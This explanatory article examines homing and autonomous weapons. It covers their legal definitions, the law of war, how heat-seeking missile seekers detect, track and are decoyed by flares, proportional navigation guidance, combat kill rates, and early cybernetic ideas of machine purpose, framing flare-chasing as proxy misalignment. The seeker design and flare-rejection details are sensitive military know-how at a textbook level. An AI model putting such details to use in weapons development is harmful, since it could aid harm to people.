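# Autonomous weapons that select and adapt to targets, and whether their goals can be kept to human intent

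## What a target-seeking weapon is, and where human intent enters

A target-seeking weapon, or homing weapon, is a missile, torpedo, bomb or drone that carries its own sensor and steers itself toward whatever that sensor is following. Engineers call the sensor and the processing behind it the seeker. A seeker follows a signature, which is a measurable trace of the target such as its heat, sound, radar echo or image. Armed forces have used such weapons since the Second World War, and drones that recognise images are also target-seeking weapons. In all of them, a person decides to attack and the weapon completes the attack some time later. In between, the weapon can end up following something the person did not intend to target.

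A fighter pilot wants to shoot down a particular bomber. She turns toward it until a tone in her headset signals that her missile has locked on, meaning that its seeker has begun to track one source of heat. Once she fires, she can do nothing more, because this missile accepts no orders in flight. If the bomber's crew releases a flare, a burning decoy that gives off heat much as an engine does, the missile may stay on the bomber, lose it and fly on, or switch to the flare. The pilot could not have predicted which from the tone, which indicates only that the seeker is tracking something hot. She meant to hit a bomber with a crew and a mission, but nothing in the missile represents the crew or the mission.

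### Unguided, guided, homing and autonomous weapons

Weapons differ in how long a person keeps a hand in the attack.

| Weapon | Who or what settles the target | What steers it after launch | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | The person who aims | Nothing | Artillery shell |
| Remotely guided | An operator, who can change the target in flight | The operator, over a wire or radio link | Remotely piloted drone |
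| Homing | The person who fires | The seeker | Heat-seeking missile |
| Autonomous | The system, within a class of targets that people have set | The system | Loitering munition, an armed drone that waits over an area, finds a target and destroys itself in the attack |

Another common vocabulary classifies weapons by the human's place in a "loop" of decisions. According to the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026), an in-the-loop weapon, such as a pistol, does nothing until a person acts. An on-the-loop weapon makes some decisions itself, but a person can always step in. An out-of-the-loop weapon selects and engages targets by itself once somebody has switched it on, and the entry's example is a sentry gun that fires at any moving object within a given area. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* points out that these labels are not agreed legal classes. They also fit the pilot's missile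 badly, because they don't separate who picks the target from who can stop the attack. The pilot picks the target but cannot stop the attack, whereas the sentry gun's commander never picks a target but can switch the gun off if he is quick enough.

Autonomy does not require artificial intelligence. *What are LAWS?*, a guide from the UN disarmament office, allows for both autonomous functions that follow pre-defined sequences of actions and behaviour that AI tools derive from data.

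### The heat-seeking missile as a borderline case

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, uses the ordinary meaning of selecting, which requires alternatives, criteria for telling them apart, and a decision that prefers some over others. By that definition, many homing weapons do not select. An anti-radiation missile follows a radar's emissions to hit the radar more accurately, but its operator has already chosen that radar. Sari places it among weapons that refine their point of impact without choosing between candidates. The same holds for the pilot's missile as long as it stays on the bomber, because the pilot selected the bomber.

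That placement is less secure when the weapon locks on after launch. In a paper that Sari quotes, the United States says that the operator in such cases "anticipates" that the weapon will find the target he intends to strike. That expectation is sound when a single bomber is flying in an empty sky, but poor when three aircraft are ahead. Sari accepts that if operators widen the search so that the seeker may choose any target of a given class within an area, the weapon begins to select targets autonomously. This can happen without any change to the hardware.

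The flare raises a separate difficulty. When a seeker has both an engine and a flare in view, its circuitry locks the missile onto one of them according to some property of the signals. No designer meant this as a choice of target, but if that is the flare, the missile finishes its flight pursuing an object that no person selected. If the object were an airliner instead, the result would be hard to tell from a bad choice by an autonomous weapon.

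### From intent to effect

The chain starts with a commander. Western armed forces speak of the commander's intent, and *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites Australian doctrine that describes it as an expression of an operation's "purpose, method and end state". In the pilot's case, the intent might be to keep bombers away from a port until the ships have left. The pilot turns this into a decision about one aircraft. Even before any machine is involved, the order may be vague, or the pilot may mistake an airliner for a bomber, and then a missile that works perfectly kills the wrong people. Intentions also go out of date. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then returns to purely civilian use before the strike arrives (*Working Paper Submitted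 to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026).

Years before this battle, and with no knowledge of it, designers gave the weapon a target profile, the description it compares with its sensor readings. In a simple heat-seeking missile, the profile is implicit in the wavelengths the detector responds to and the way the seeker treats one hot spot among several. It amounts to something like "a small hot source against a cooler background". The missile therefore pursues heat as a proxy for the bomber. A proxy is a measurable quantity that a machine pursues in place of what people want from it. A profile can admit too much, since airliners and friendly fighters also have hot engines, or too little, as when the bomber's own structure hides its engines from the seeker.

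The sensor measures a signal, not the object itself. The sun or a flare can produce a signal that fits a bomber's profile, and cloud can hide a real bomber. A simple seeker has no other data to check the match against.

The last element is the object the weapon hits, along with anything the explosion and wreckage reach. The missile may follow the right engine and still explode beside a second aircraft that crosses its path. If it brings down a bomber on a town, the crash kills people who were not in any target profile.

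Human intent, meaning what people want a weapon to hit and to spare, thus enters through the designers, the commander and the pilot at the moment of firing, but not after that. Sari describes a similar pattern in military targeting generally. Under NATO doctrine, target selection narrows a pool of candidates in stages, and a weapon that compares objects with a profile performs only tasks near the end of that process, after people or other systems have made earlier choices. With an autonomous weapon, people stop narrowing sooner than the pilot did with the missile. They specify "enemy vehicles in this zone" rather than "that bomber".

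### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Most governments and campaigners define autonomous weapons by their ability to select and engage targets. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets ...". Heyns used nearly the same words in his 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, and the ICRC's definition is close to both. Lundgren and Wood (2026) call this the standard view in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

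States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Their group of governmental experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair in a transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". An earlier draft, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), made explicit that a weapon still meets the definition when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets.

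Before the adoption, the chair stated for the record how the group understood the passage, and the United Nations has published a machine-made transcript of his remarks. On that understanding, whether the definition covers a system depends on what the system can do, not on what it was designed for. The definition covers a weapon that itself determines what to attack within a class of targets. The chair contrasted such a class with a specific group that the attackers have determined themselves, such as one formation they have identified. This implies that the definition does not cover a weapon confined to that formation.

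He did not mention homing missiles, which could be classed as autonomous or not. The pilot chose the target, which is a reason to exclude the missile. But the missile can switch to another aircraft and destroy it without anyone intervening, and if only capability counts, the pilot's intent is irrelevant. The Pentagon avoids the problem with a separate category, the semi-autonomous weapon, which is *intended* to engage only targets that an operator has selected. By that test, a heat-seeking missile is not autonomous, however often it strays. The UN wording probably excludes it too, since states with large stocks of such missiles joined the consensus and are unlikely to have thought the wording covered them.

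The disagreement is clearer over mines. The researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde argues in Arab News' *‘A moral red line’?* that an anti-personnel mine is autonomous "in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it". Lundgren and Wood also find that the standard view includes landmines. Sari holds that a mine merely reacts, since it typically doesn't apply criteria or compare candidates.

Automatic air defences fit the definition better. Phalanx, a US Navy gun that searches for, tracks and fires on incoming threats without operator input, entered service in 1980, according to Sari. Such systems have caused little controversy. E-International Relations' *‘Effective, Deployable, Accountable’* (2021) says this is because they work within strict parameters that they cannot alter, and because shooting at ordnance raises few legal or ethical problems.

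Lundgren and Wood think the standard view is too broad for most purposes. Read literally, it covers a combat dog and a chatbot that picks out people online and sends them propaganda. They also find the UN wording too broad, because a weapon for use only against equipment can still kill when debris falls on an inhabited area. They criticize the narrow definitions more strongly. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", so it could declare that it had none. Other narrow definitions include weapons that alter their own rules of operation in the field. Lundgren and Wood think no state could lawfully deploy such weapons, so these definitions settle the legal question in advance. Their own proposal keeps the standard wording, limits it to machines, and adds "if properly functioning" so that a broken weapon is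 still regulated.

Sari would focus less on the verbs and more on how tasks are divided between operator and system. His approach is more useful for the question of intent, because a missile that switches from the bomber to an airliner poses the same problem whatever a treaty calls it.

### Distinction, proportionality and alignment

The law of war applies to all of these weapons, old and new. Distinction is the duty to attack only military targets, never civilians or their property. Proportionality forbids attacking a military target if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. These include verifying that the target is military.

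The pilot can do much of this before she fires. She can look at the bomber's shape and markings, see whether it is over open sea or a city, and wait. The seeker detects only heat, which does not indicate what the bomber looks like, where it is flying, or how many people live under its flight path, let alone whether saving the ships is worth their lives.

Someone who activates an autonomous weapon is worse placed, because they may not know which target it will strike, or when or where. Sari concludes that the operator cannot fully meet the duty to verify at activation, because the duty applies to the actual person or object under attack and continues until someone or something has identified it. The proportionality assessment must also wait, since nobody can weigh civilian harm against the value of a target that may not be military. According to Sari, the ICRC suggests that the operator must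 complete verification before launch. That is easier for a tank or a warship, which is military by nature and likely to remain so until impact, than for people. The ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of unlawful harm, including to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. For the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, the problem is that military rules, unlike the rules in a program, always require interpretation in a particular situation. She argues that applying the principle of distinction requires awareness of that situation.

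In artificial intelligence research, alignment means agreement between what a system pursues and what its users intend. The term can apply to a missile, which has no experiences, because it only requires steering that keeps correcting toward something. A missile whose motor fails is broken, but every part of a missile that follows a flare may work exactly as designed. That missile is misaligned because it pursues heat, while the pilot intended it to hit the bomber. On most flights the heat it follows comes from the bomber, so the weapon is useful, but trials with only bombers in the sky would not reveal the difference.

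Whether a weapon is aligned depends on whose intention is used as the standard. If the pilot mistakes an airliner for a bomber and the missile destroys it, the missile did what she meant it to do, but not what her commander wanted. Alignment in this sense also doesn't make an attack lawful. If a missile hits a hospital because its user wants the hospital destroyed, it is aligned with his intention, but the attack is still a war crime. *Warfare* uses "alignment" to mean agreement with "just" war practices, which is a standard for the users as much as for the machine.

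## How a heat-seeking missile finds, follows and loses its target

Whether a heat-seeking missile keeps following a bomber or turns toward a flare depends on what its seeker measures and how the missile uses that measurement to steer.

Every warm object gives off infrared radiation, and hotter ones give off more. A heat-seeking missile steers by this radiation and sends out no signal of its own, so the target's crew don't get the warning that a radar beam would give them. The missile's seeker can also follow heat sources other than aircraft. US Navy engineers developed the Sidewinder, now the most widely used air-to-air missile in the West, at a laboratory in China Lake, California. Wally Schirra, a naval aviator who later became an astronaut, recalled visiting the laboratory and watching the seeker follow his cigarette.

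### Heat and the detector

A jet aircraft gives off infrared radiation from both its exhaust and its fuselage. The exhaust is the brightest source, and its carbon dioxide radiates strongly at a wavelength of about 4.2 micrometres, roughly six times that of red light. The fuselage is much cooler, although the air heats it at high speed. Seekers that can detect the fuselage also work at longer wavelengths, between about 8 and 13 micrometres, where the atmosphere absorbs less.

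German engineers studied these emissions during the Second World War. They calculated that a seeker could follow a three-engined bomber from 5 kilometres away to within about a tenth of a degree. They also found that clouds reflect infrared radiation in amounts that vary greatly across the sky, a problem every later designer had to deal with. The war ended before they had fitted a seeker to a working missile.

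The detector is a small piece of material whose electrical output changes when infrared radiation falls on it. Older seekers mostly use lead sulphide, and newer ones use indium antimonide or mercury cadmium telluride. All of these work better when cold. A warm detector produces its own background signal, and the window in front of the detector adds more as the air heats the window in flight. Together they can mask a weak signal from the target.

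The first mass-produced Sidewinder, the AIM-9B, had an uncooled sensor. Only hot exhaust gave it a strong enough signal, so pilots had to fire from behind the target. Young (2021), in *Freedom's "Flying Snake"*, a history of the Sidewinder, describes a Libyan pilot who forgot this in 1981 and fired a Soviet copy of the AIM-9B head-on at an American fighter. The missile missed, and within two minutes the Americans had shot down both Libyan aircraft.

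Cooling the detector removes most of this limit. The British Firestreak, in service from 1958, used ammonia to cool its detector to minus 180 degrees Celsius, and later missiles use a compressed gas such as argon. A cold detector can pick up the fainter radiation from an aircraft's front and sides, and engineers call a missile that can do this "all-aspect". But a more sensitive detector also picks up more background radiation, so the seeker needs a better way to distinguish an aircraft from other warm objects.

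### Turning direction into an electrical signal

A bare detector measures how much radiation arrives but not where it comes from. Early detectors accepted radiation from a cone 100 degrees wide or more, and a target anywhere in that cone produced the same output. A telescope in front of the detector narrows the view. A view one degree wide gives good accuracy and shuts out most of the background, but a moving target soon leaves it. Designers would like a view of ten degrees or more to keep the target in sight.

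Designers usually accept a fairly wide view and have the seeker work out the target's direction within it. The seeker also sits on a gimbal, a pivoting mount that lets it point at the target while the missile's nose points elsewhere.

The oldest practical method uses a spinning disc. In the German wartime seeker known as Hamburg, half of the disc was clear and half was black. Suppose a warm object lies above the missile's centre line. Its radiation reaches the detector while the clear half of the disc is at the top, and then the black half blocks it, so the detector's output switches on and off once per turn. A circuit compares this output with a second signal that keeps time with the disc's rotation. If the object moves from the twelve o'clock position to three o'clock, the output switches on a quarter of a turn later, which is 2.5 thousandths of a second on a disc that spins 100 times a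 second, as in one Sidewinder of the Vietnam period. The circuit converts this delay into a command to turn right instead of up.

This indicates which way the missile should turn but not how far. That was enough against ships, which hardly move while a missile approaches. Against aircraft, designers wanted gentler corrections for small errors, so they replaced the half-black disc with one patterned with dark spokes. The spokes chop the radiation into rapid pulses. They are wide near the rim and narrow near the centre, so the strength of the signal can indicate how far off-centre the object is.

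The spokes also roughly separate heat sources by size. The image of a distant engine is small enough to pass through one gap at a time, so it produces pulses. A sunlit cloud covers several spokes at once and produces a nearly steady output, which the circuit filters out. The spacing of the spokes and the detector material therefore set the seeker's implicit target profile. The Sidewinder's engineers also fed the signal to the pilot's headset, where she hears it as a growl before she fires.

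At the centre of the spoked disc, the spokes are so narrow that even a small image covers several of them, and the circuit filters out the target as if it were a cloud. The signal therefore fades when the missile is pointing where it should. Early missiles had a worse problem near the end of the flight because their fins could only move from one extreme to the other. Small movements of the target across the centre set off violent corrections, and the missile could pass so wide that it needed a large warhead to do any damage.

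A later design keeps the disc still and spins a slightly tilted mirror, which moves the target's image round the disc in a circle. When the target is dead ahead, the circle is centred and the pulses arrive at an even rate. When the target is off to one side, the circle shifts. With a mirror tilted by 5 degrees and a target 10 degrees to the left, the image moves between 5 and 15 degrees from the centre. The pulses come faster when the image is closer to the centre, where the spokes are close together, and slower when it is farther out, where they are widely spaced. The size of this variation indicates how far the target is from dead ahead, and its timing indicates the direction. A centred target still produces a strong signal. The fins can also move smoothly, in proportion to the error, which reduced the typical miss to as little as a metre.

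Other seekers sweep a very narrow view across the sky in a petal-shaped pattern and store the readings to build a rough picture. Modern short-range missiles instead use imaging seekers, which have a grid of detectors like the sensor in a digital camera. The grid in the AIM-9X, the current Sidewinder, is 128 by 128, or 16,384 detectors. A processor can use the image to find an outline, measure its size and steer toward a particular part of the aircraft. The image contains far more information than the growl in a pilot's headset, but the processor still compares a pattern of heat with a profile, whether engineers wrote that profile by hand or derived it from examples, as in learned image recognition.

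### Lock-on before and after launch

Most heat-seeking missiles lock on while still on the rail. The pilot points the seeker at the target by turning the aircraft or by using a radar or helmet sight. When the tone sounds, she releases the seeker to move on its gimbal, and it follows that heat source even if her aircraft turns. Then she fires. The gimbal lets the seeker keep the target in view during the first moments of flight, when the missile is too slow for its fins to steer it. The Germans had met this problem with a glide bomb meant to carry the Hamburg seeker. After release, the bomb flew so slowly that it barely responded to its controls, and the target sometimes slid out of view.

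With lock-on before launch, the pilot can see the bomber and hear a tone when the seeker has found heat in roughly that direction. The wider the seeker's view, the less reliable this check is. The AIM-9B's view was 4 degrees across, the width of about eight full moons side by side, which is enough to include a second aircraft or the edge of the sun. The tone also doesn't indicate whether the seeker will be able to track the target over the next few seconds. American pilots over Vietnam often fired as soon as they heard it, from angles at which the target's engine soon disappeared behind its airframe or moved out of view. Their instructors later taught them to manoeuvre first into a position from which the seeker could keep tracking.

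With lock-on after launch, the pilot cannot check before firing that the seeker has locked on to the intended target. The Soviet R-73 introduced this ability to attack a target that the seeker cannot yet detect. The missile first turns in the direction that the launching aircraft has given it, and then its seeker tries to lock on. Combined with a helmet sight, this lets a pilot attack an aircraft off to one side without first turning toward it. This alarmed Western air forces and led them to develop missiles with similar abilities.

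The difference matters for intent because the pilot of an R-73 has chosen a direction but not yet a heat source. The seeker then tracks whatever source in that direction passes its tests.

### Proportional navigation

The missile still has to reach the source, which is usually moving. It will reach a bomber sooner if it heads for where the bomber will be. If it kept its nose on the bomber instead, it would have to turn continually and would end up chasing it from behind. When a bomber crosses the line of sight at a right angle and the missile flies twice as fast, the missile has to aim 30 degrees ahead of it.

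A simple missile does not calculate those 30 degrees. It follows a rule that engineers call proportional navigation, which Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd (2010), in *Basic Principles of Homing Guidance*, describe as one of the oldest and most common ways to guide a homing missile. In its basic form the rule is:

a = N × Vc × ω

- a is the sideways acceleration that the guidance system commands, at right angles to the line of sight, in metres per second squared.
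- N is a fixed number that the designers choose, usually between 3 and 5.
- Vc is the closing speed, the rate at which the distance between missile and target shrinks, in metres per second.
- ω is the rate at which the line of sight turns, in radians per second. The line of sight is the straight line from missile to target, and one radian is about 57 degrees.

If N = 4, the closing speed is 600 metres per second and the line of sight turns at 0.02 radians per second (a little over one degree per second), the rule gives an acceleration of 4 × 600 × 0.02 = 48 metres per second squared. This is about 4.9 g, or 4.9 times the acceleration due to gravity at the earth's surface. The missile turns in the same direction as the line of sight.

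Sailors know the principle behind the rule, which is that two ships will collide if each stays on the same compass bearing from the other as they get closer. The target's motion relative to the missile has one part along the line of sight, which shortens the distance, and one part across it, which turns the line. The part across equals the distance multiplied by ω, the rate at which the line turns. When ω is zero, all of the relative motion runs along the line, and if the distance is shrinking it must eventually reach zero. According to Palumbo and colleagues, the missile will intercept the target if the line of sight does not turn, the gap is already closing, and the missile can at least match the target's acceleration along the line.

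It remains to show that the rule brings ω to zero. Their equations of motion give, for a target in straight and steady flight,

R × (rate of change of ω) = 2 × Vc × ω − a

where R is the distance. The first term on the right describes what happens without any steering. Any rotation of the line of sight speeds up as the distance shrinks, much as a car on the road seems to sweep past fastest when it is nearest. The second term is the missile's correction. Putting N × Vc × ω in place of a leaves

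R × (rate of change of ω) = −(N − 2) × Vc × ω

If N is greater than 2, the right-hand side always has the opposite sign to ω, so the rotation dies away. If N is less than 2, the rotation grows and the missile misses. Palumbo and colleagues therefore require N > 2 for the rule.

Suppose the missile is 3,000 metres from its target and the closing speed stays constant, leaving five seconds to impact. The sideways part of the relative motion is 3,000 × 0.02 = 60 metres per second, so without steering the missile would miss by about 300 metres. With N = 4, the missile does most of its turning early and flies almost straight at the end, because the line of sight's rotation rate falls with the square of the time remaining. Halfway through, the rotation rate is a quarter of its first value, 0.005 radians per second, and the commanded acceleration has fallen from 4.9 g to 1.2 g. With one second left,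 the command is about 0.2 g.

A turning target is harder to hit. If it turns steadily across the line of sight, then by the same equation the missile's acceleration has to approach N ÷ (N − 2) times the target's. For N = 4 that ratio is two, so the missile may need nearly 12 g against a fighter turning at 6 g. According to *Modern Homing Missile Guidance Theory and Techniques* (Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd, 2010), by the mid-1970s engineers expected aircraft and missiles so fast or agile that proportional navigation might fail against them. They turned to optimal control theory, the mathematics of finding the best steering for a stated objective. This guidance can outperform proportional navigation, but it usually needs more information about how the target is moving.

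Early Sidewinders needed little equipment to steer by proportional navigation. The seeker's spinning mirror was also a gyroscope, which keeps pointing in one direction unless something pushes it. To hold the mirror on a moving target, the electronics had to push it round at the rate at which the line of sight was turning. The voltage this took was therefore a measure of ω, and the designers amplified it to move the fins. The formula also includes the closing speed, which a radar can measure from the change in frequency of the echo but an infrared seeker can hardly measure at all. The Sidewinder used a fixed amplification instead, which follows the formula only approximately but works well enough.

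Nothing in the formula is specific to aircraft, and the rule works just as well for other pairs of moving objects. Spacecraft use versions of it to meet in orbit. The robber fly *Holcocephala fusca* intercepts prey in a way that fits the rule with N at about 3.

Because the missile keeps measuring and correcting its course, the rule can tolerate a poor first estimate, an imperfect sensor and a target that turns unexpectedly. The missile's information also improves as it approaches, which is why Palumbo (2010), in *Guest Editor's Introduction*, considers homing the most accurate form of missile guidance. But this feedback only corrects errors in the missile's course toward the source it is tracking, so if that source is the wrong one, the missile gets increasingly good information about the wrong object.

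### Results in combat

The success rates that writers most often quote rise steeply from one generation of missile to the next.

| Missile | War | Firings that brought down a target | Seeker and design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | Vietnam, 1965–68 | 9% of 54 | Designed against slow bombers; exploded only on a direct hit |
| Sidewinder B | Vietnam | 14% | Uncooled; usable only from behind |
| Sidewinder D | Vietnam | 19% | Narrower view, faster tracking, longer range |
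| Sidewinder L | Falklands, 1982 | 82% | Usable from any angle; better at rejecting the sun and clouds |

Other accounts broadly support these figures. The Air Force Armament Museum's *AIM-4 Falcon* records five kills for that missile, or 9% of 54. *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield*, from the Washington defence research institute CSBA, counts 29 Sidewinder hits in 187 launches, or 16%, during Operation Rolling Thunder, the American bombing campaign of 1965 to 1968. Young puts the kill rate at roughly 10 to 15% by the end of that campaign and at more than 80% in the Falklands. The two disagree about the Gulf War of 1991, where CSBA gives the Sidewinder 67% and Young over 80%. CSBA counts hits and Young counts kills, but that difference can't explain the gap, since a missile has to hit or nearly hit its target to kill it.

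The table does not measure how good the seekers were. In 1958, in the Sidewinder's first war, Nationalist Chinese pilots used the B model against Communist Chinese fighters over the Taiwan Strait. Young reports a kill rate of around 60% from combat and testing in that period. Within ten years, the rate in combat over Vietnam had fallen to a quarter of that or less.

Young attributes the early success to favourable conditions. The fights took place at high altitude, where a jet engine stands out against cold air. The Communist pilots did not know what the new weapon could do, and by chance no one fired toward the sun or against cloud. Over North Vietnam, Soviet-built anti-aircraft missiles forced American aircraft down to medium and low altitudes, where the air was hot and humid and the ground was full of heat sources. Sidewinders often homed in on something other than the intended fighter.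 Crews with little training for such fights fired from outside the missile's envelope, the range of distances and angles from which it can succeed. North Vietnamese pilots who spotted a launch could often turn too tightly for the missile to follow. Hurried ground crews damaged some missiles before takeoff.

American crews often had to identify an aircraft by eye before they fired at it. This was the check that best tied the missile to the pilot's intention, but it also made the missile more likely to miss. *Against the MiGs in Vietnam* quotes General William Momyer, who commanded the Seventh Air Force, complaining that it gave up the advantage of detecting an enemy fighter 30 to 35 miles away. The book also quotes an Air Force report from the period, which found that by the time crews had identified a target, their fighters were sometimes no longer in a position to launch. These drawbacks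 don't show that the check was a mistake, because the figures do not include the friendly aircraft it may have saved.

In 1972 the US Air Force and Navy fought the same opponent with different versions of the missile and different training. The Air Force struggled to exceed a 10% success rate. In one set of records, its crews tried to launch 71 E-model Sidewinders and brought down six aircraft. The recorded causes include poor training, shots from outside the missile's envelope, weak tones, and difficulty interpreting the tones. The Navy had founded its Top Gun fighter school and replaced the missile's older electronics with more reliable solid-state circuits. Its crews did so well that North Vietnamese fighters began to avoid them. Young credits both changes, but their effects can't be separated from his account alone. Duddy (2025), in *FLASHBACK*, a note from an Air Force history office,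 judges that modest design improvements during the war did little to improve results. That judgment fits the Air Force's experience better than the Navy's, and it suggests that training mattered a great deal.

The same caution applies to the 82% in the Falklands. The L model was a much better missile, but British pilots had also trained against aircraft like the ones they met, and controllers aboard ship positioned them well for each interception. The Argentine missiles worked only from behind, so British pilots flew straight at their opponents to deny them a shot. Most of the misses happened because the target flew out of range, which has little to do with the seeker.

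These totals count a launch as a failure whether the motor broke up, the fuse did not go off, the target outran the missile or the seeker drifted to a hot patch of ground. A 14% success rate therefore does not show how many of the other 86% of missiles followed the wrong thing. Young's account shows only that this happened often enough for crews and historians to remark on it.

### Why a flare works, and how seekers reject one

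A flare typically contains magnesium or another metal that burns at thousands of degrees, far hotter than jet exhaust. But even a dim flare could be enough to draw away a missile with a spinning-disc seeker, because of the weak spot at the centre of the disc.

A missile with such a seeker was especially easy to draw away when it was tracking well, because the target's image was then close to the centre of the disc, where the signal almost vanishes. Suppose the pilot's missile is of this type and is following the bomber well when the crew release a flare. The flare slows down sharply in the air and falls behind, so its image moves outward across the disc and its signal grows stronger. The circuit steers by the stronger signal, and the missile turns until the flare is in the centre, where the flare's signal fades too. If the bomber is still in view, its image is now off-centre and its signal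 returns, so the missile could in principle swing back. Usually, though, the bomber has flown out of the seeker's narrow view by then, and the seeker cannot find it again.

The spinning-mirror design removed the flare's built-in advantage, because a centred target keeps producing a signal. But the flare produces a signal too, and the seeker cannot distinguish it from the aircraft's. Designers found several measurable differences between flares and aircraft that a seeker could use to separate them.

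One difference is colour, meaning infrared wavelength. A two-colour seeker measures two infrared bands. The hot exhaust is brightest in one, and the cooler body of the aircraft also shows up in the other, so the aircraft's measured position differs slightly between them. A simple flare appears at the same point in both, so the seeker can discard it. Recent versions of the Stinger, an American shoulder-fired missile, compare infrared with ultraviolet, because burning metal gives off ultraviolet differently from an engine burning jet fuel.

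A seeker can also use motion to distinguish a flare from an aircraft, because the flare almost stops while the aircraft keeps flying. A seeker that stores the target's position from one scan to the next can predict where the signal should appear and ignore signals that come from elsewhere or move too fast relative to the target. An imaging seeker can do this and also measure size. A flare is a small point, an aircraft at close range has an extended shape, and a cloud is much larger than either.

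These rules rely on differences that usually exist between aircraft and flares, and flare makers can reduce some of them. Some modern flares burn with a spectrum close to an engine's, which weakens the colour test, and others travel in ways that weaken the motion test. Designers can make the tests stricter, but a test strict enough to reject every flare would sometimes reject the aircraft too.

A missile that loses its target may burn out without hitting anything, but it can also start following the next heat source that passes its tests. Decoyed missiles have hit bystanders this way.

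### Adapting without learning

Such a missile adapts to its target in a limited sense. When the bomber turns left, the line of sight begins to turn the same way, and the missile follows. As the bomber gets closer, its signal strengthens, and a circuit turns down the amplification to keep the steering from becoming too violent. Some Sidewinders can move their optics through a search pattern to find a target that is not straight ahead. If a target disappears briefly, a seeker with a memory can pick it up again, provided a signal returns at about the place and time the rules predict.

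The missile follows rules that do not change during the flight. The direction of the mirror, the angle of the fins and the stored position of the target vary from moment to moment, but the value of N, the pattern on the disc and the tests for a flare stay as the designers set them. A missile that goes after a flare does not get better at recognising flares, and other missiles of the same model will respond to the same signals in the same way.

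People do the learning. During the war, after the poor results of Rolling Thunder, the Navy's engineers and instructors changed the missile and the training. Young relates that they added a processor to the M model in the 1980s to help distinguish a target from decoys and natural sources of heat. Each change took years and reflected what people had understood about earlier failures.

Fixed rules make the missile easier to analyse, since engineers can present the same signals again and expect the same response. Its behaviour in battle is still not easy to predict, because the result can depend on details the pilot cannot know in advance, such as the moment a flare ignites or the angle of the sun. The rules can also reflect only the conditions that their designers had in mind.

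Tests of one export model, the AIM-9P, showed how narrow those conditions can be. The missile rejected American flares but followed Soviet ones, which differed in brightness, burning time and the way they separated from the aircraft. In June 2017 a US Navy pilot fired an AIM-9X at a Syrian Su-22, but the missile failed to track it, and he shot the aircraft down with a radar-guided missile instead. One unconfirmed theory is that engineers had again tested the Sidewinder mainly against American flares. In the AIM-9P, at least, the test for a decoy was itself a proxy, because it could reliably separate aircraft only from the kinds of flares its designers had available. Newer seekers use far better evidence than the spinning disc did, but they too follow a signal that usually but not always accompanies the intended aircraft.

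## What it means for a weapon to have a goal without being conscious

Engineers say that a missile chases a bomber or prefers a flare, though few of them think the missile experiences anything. Since the first homing weapons, philosophers have argued about whether such words describe the machine or only the people who built and fired it. The dispute matters for keeping weapons to human intent, because a weapon can depart from what people wanted only if it has a goal of its own.

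### The torpedo and the clock

During the Second World War, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to help anti-aircraft gunners. A shell takes time to climb, so the device had to predict from tracking data where an aircraft would be when the shell arrived. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as a process that shrinks the gap between the current state and an intended one. His friend Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist, was interested in how animals do this.

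In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) defined purpose in a way that covers both animals and machines. They ignored what a thing is made of and looked only at how it and its surroundings affect each other. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed toward a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A roulette wheel fails this test because its makers designed it to be purposeless. A clock also fails because, although it serves a purpose and runs in an orderly way, its hands don't move toward a final state. A gun fails because, although it can help someone hit a target, it works just as well when fired at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism passes, and Rosenblueth and his colleagues called such machines "intrinsically purposeful".

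Unlike the gun, the torpedo and the heat-seeking missile have negative feedback, which means that the remaining error controls what the machine does next. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require such feedback, but they also allowed for purposeful acts without it, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for the snake to correct.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) ranks purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba only follows a source, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be. A missile that steers by proportional navigation is hard to place on this scale because it heads for a point ahead of its target, as the cat does, but doesn't calculate the target's future position. Since the paper's method considers only behaviour, it would presumably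 have to rank the missile with the cat.

A machine can have a goal, in the sense used in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), and be bad at reaching it. The paper describes a machine that follows a moving light but turns too far each time. Each overshoot leaves a larger error on the other side, so the machine turns back harder and swings more widely until it misses the light. The paper compares this to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, whose hand swings so much as he lifts a glass of water to his mouth that he spills it.

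### Taylor, and the car that follows a man

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, thought the definitions were too broad and left the notion of a goal obscure. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, noted that under the definition of behaviour, a motionless object "behaves" if the things around it move. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, summarises his more serious objections, which concern the goal itself. If a goal has to be an object in the surroundings, then the knights who searched for the Holy Grail had no goal, because there was no Grail. Taylor argued that even a torpedo's goal is the destruction of the ship, not the ship. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless mechanism without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

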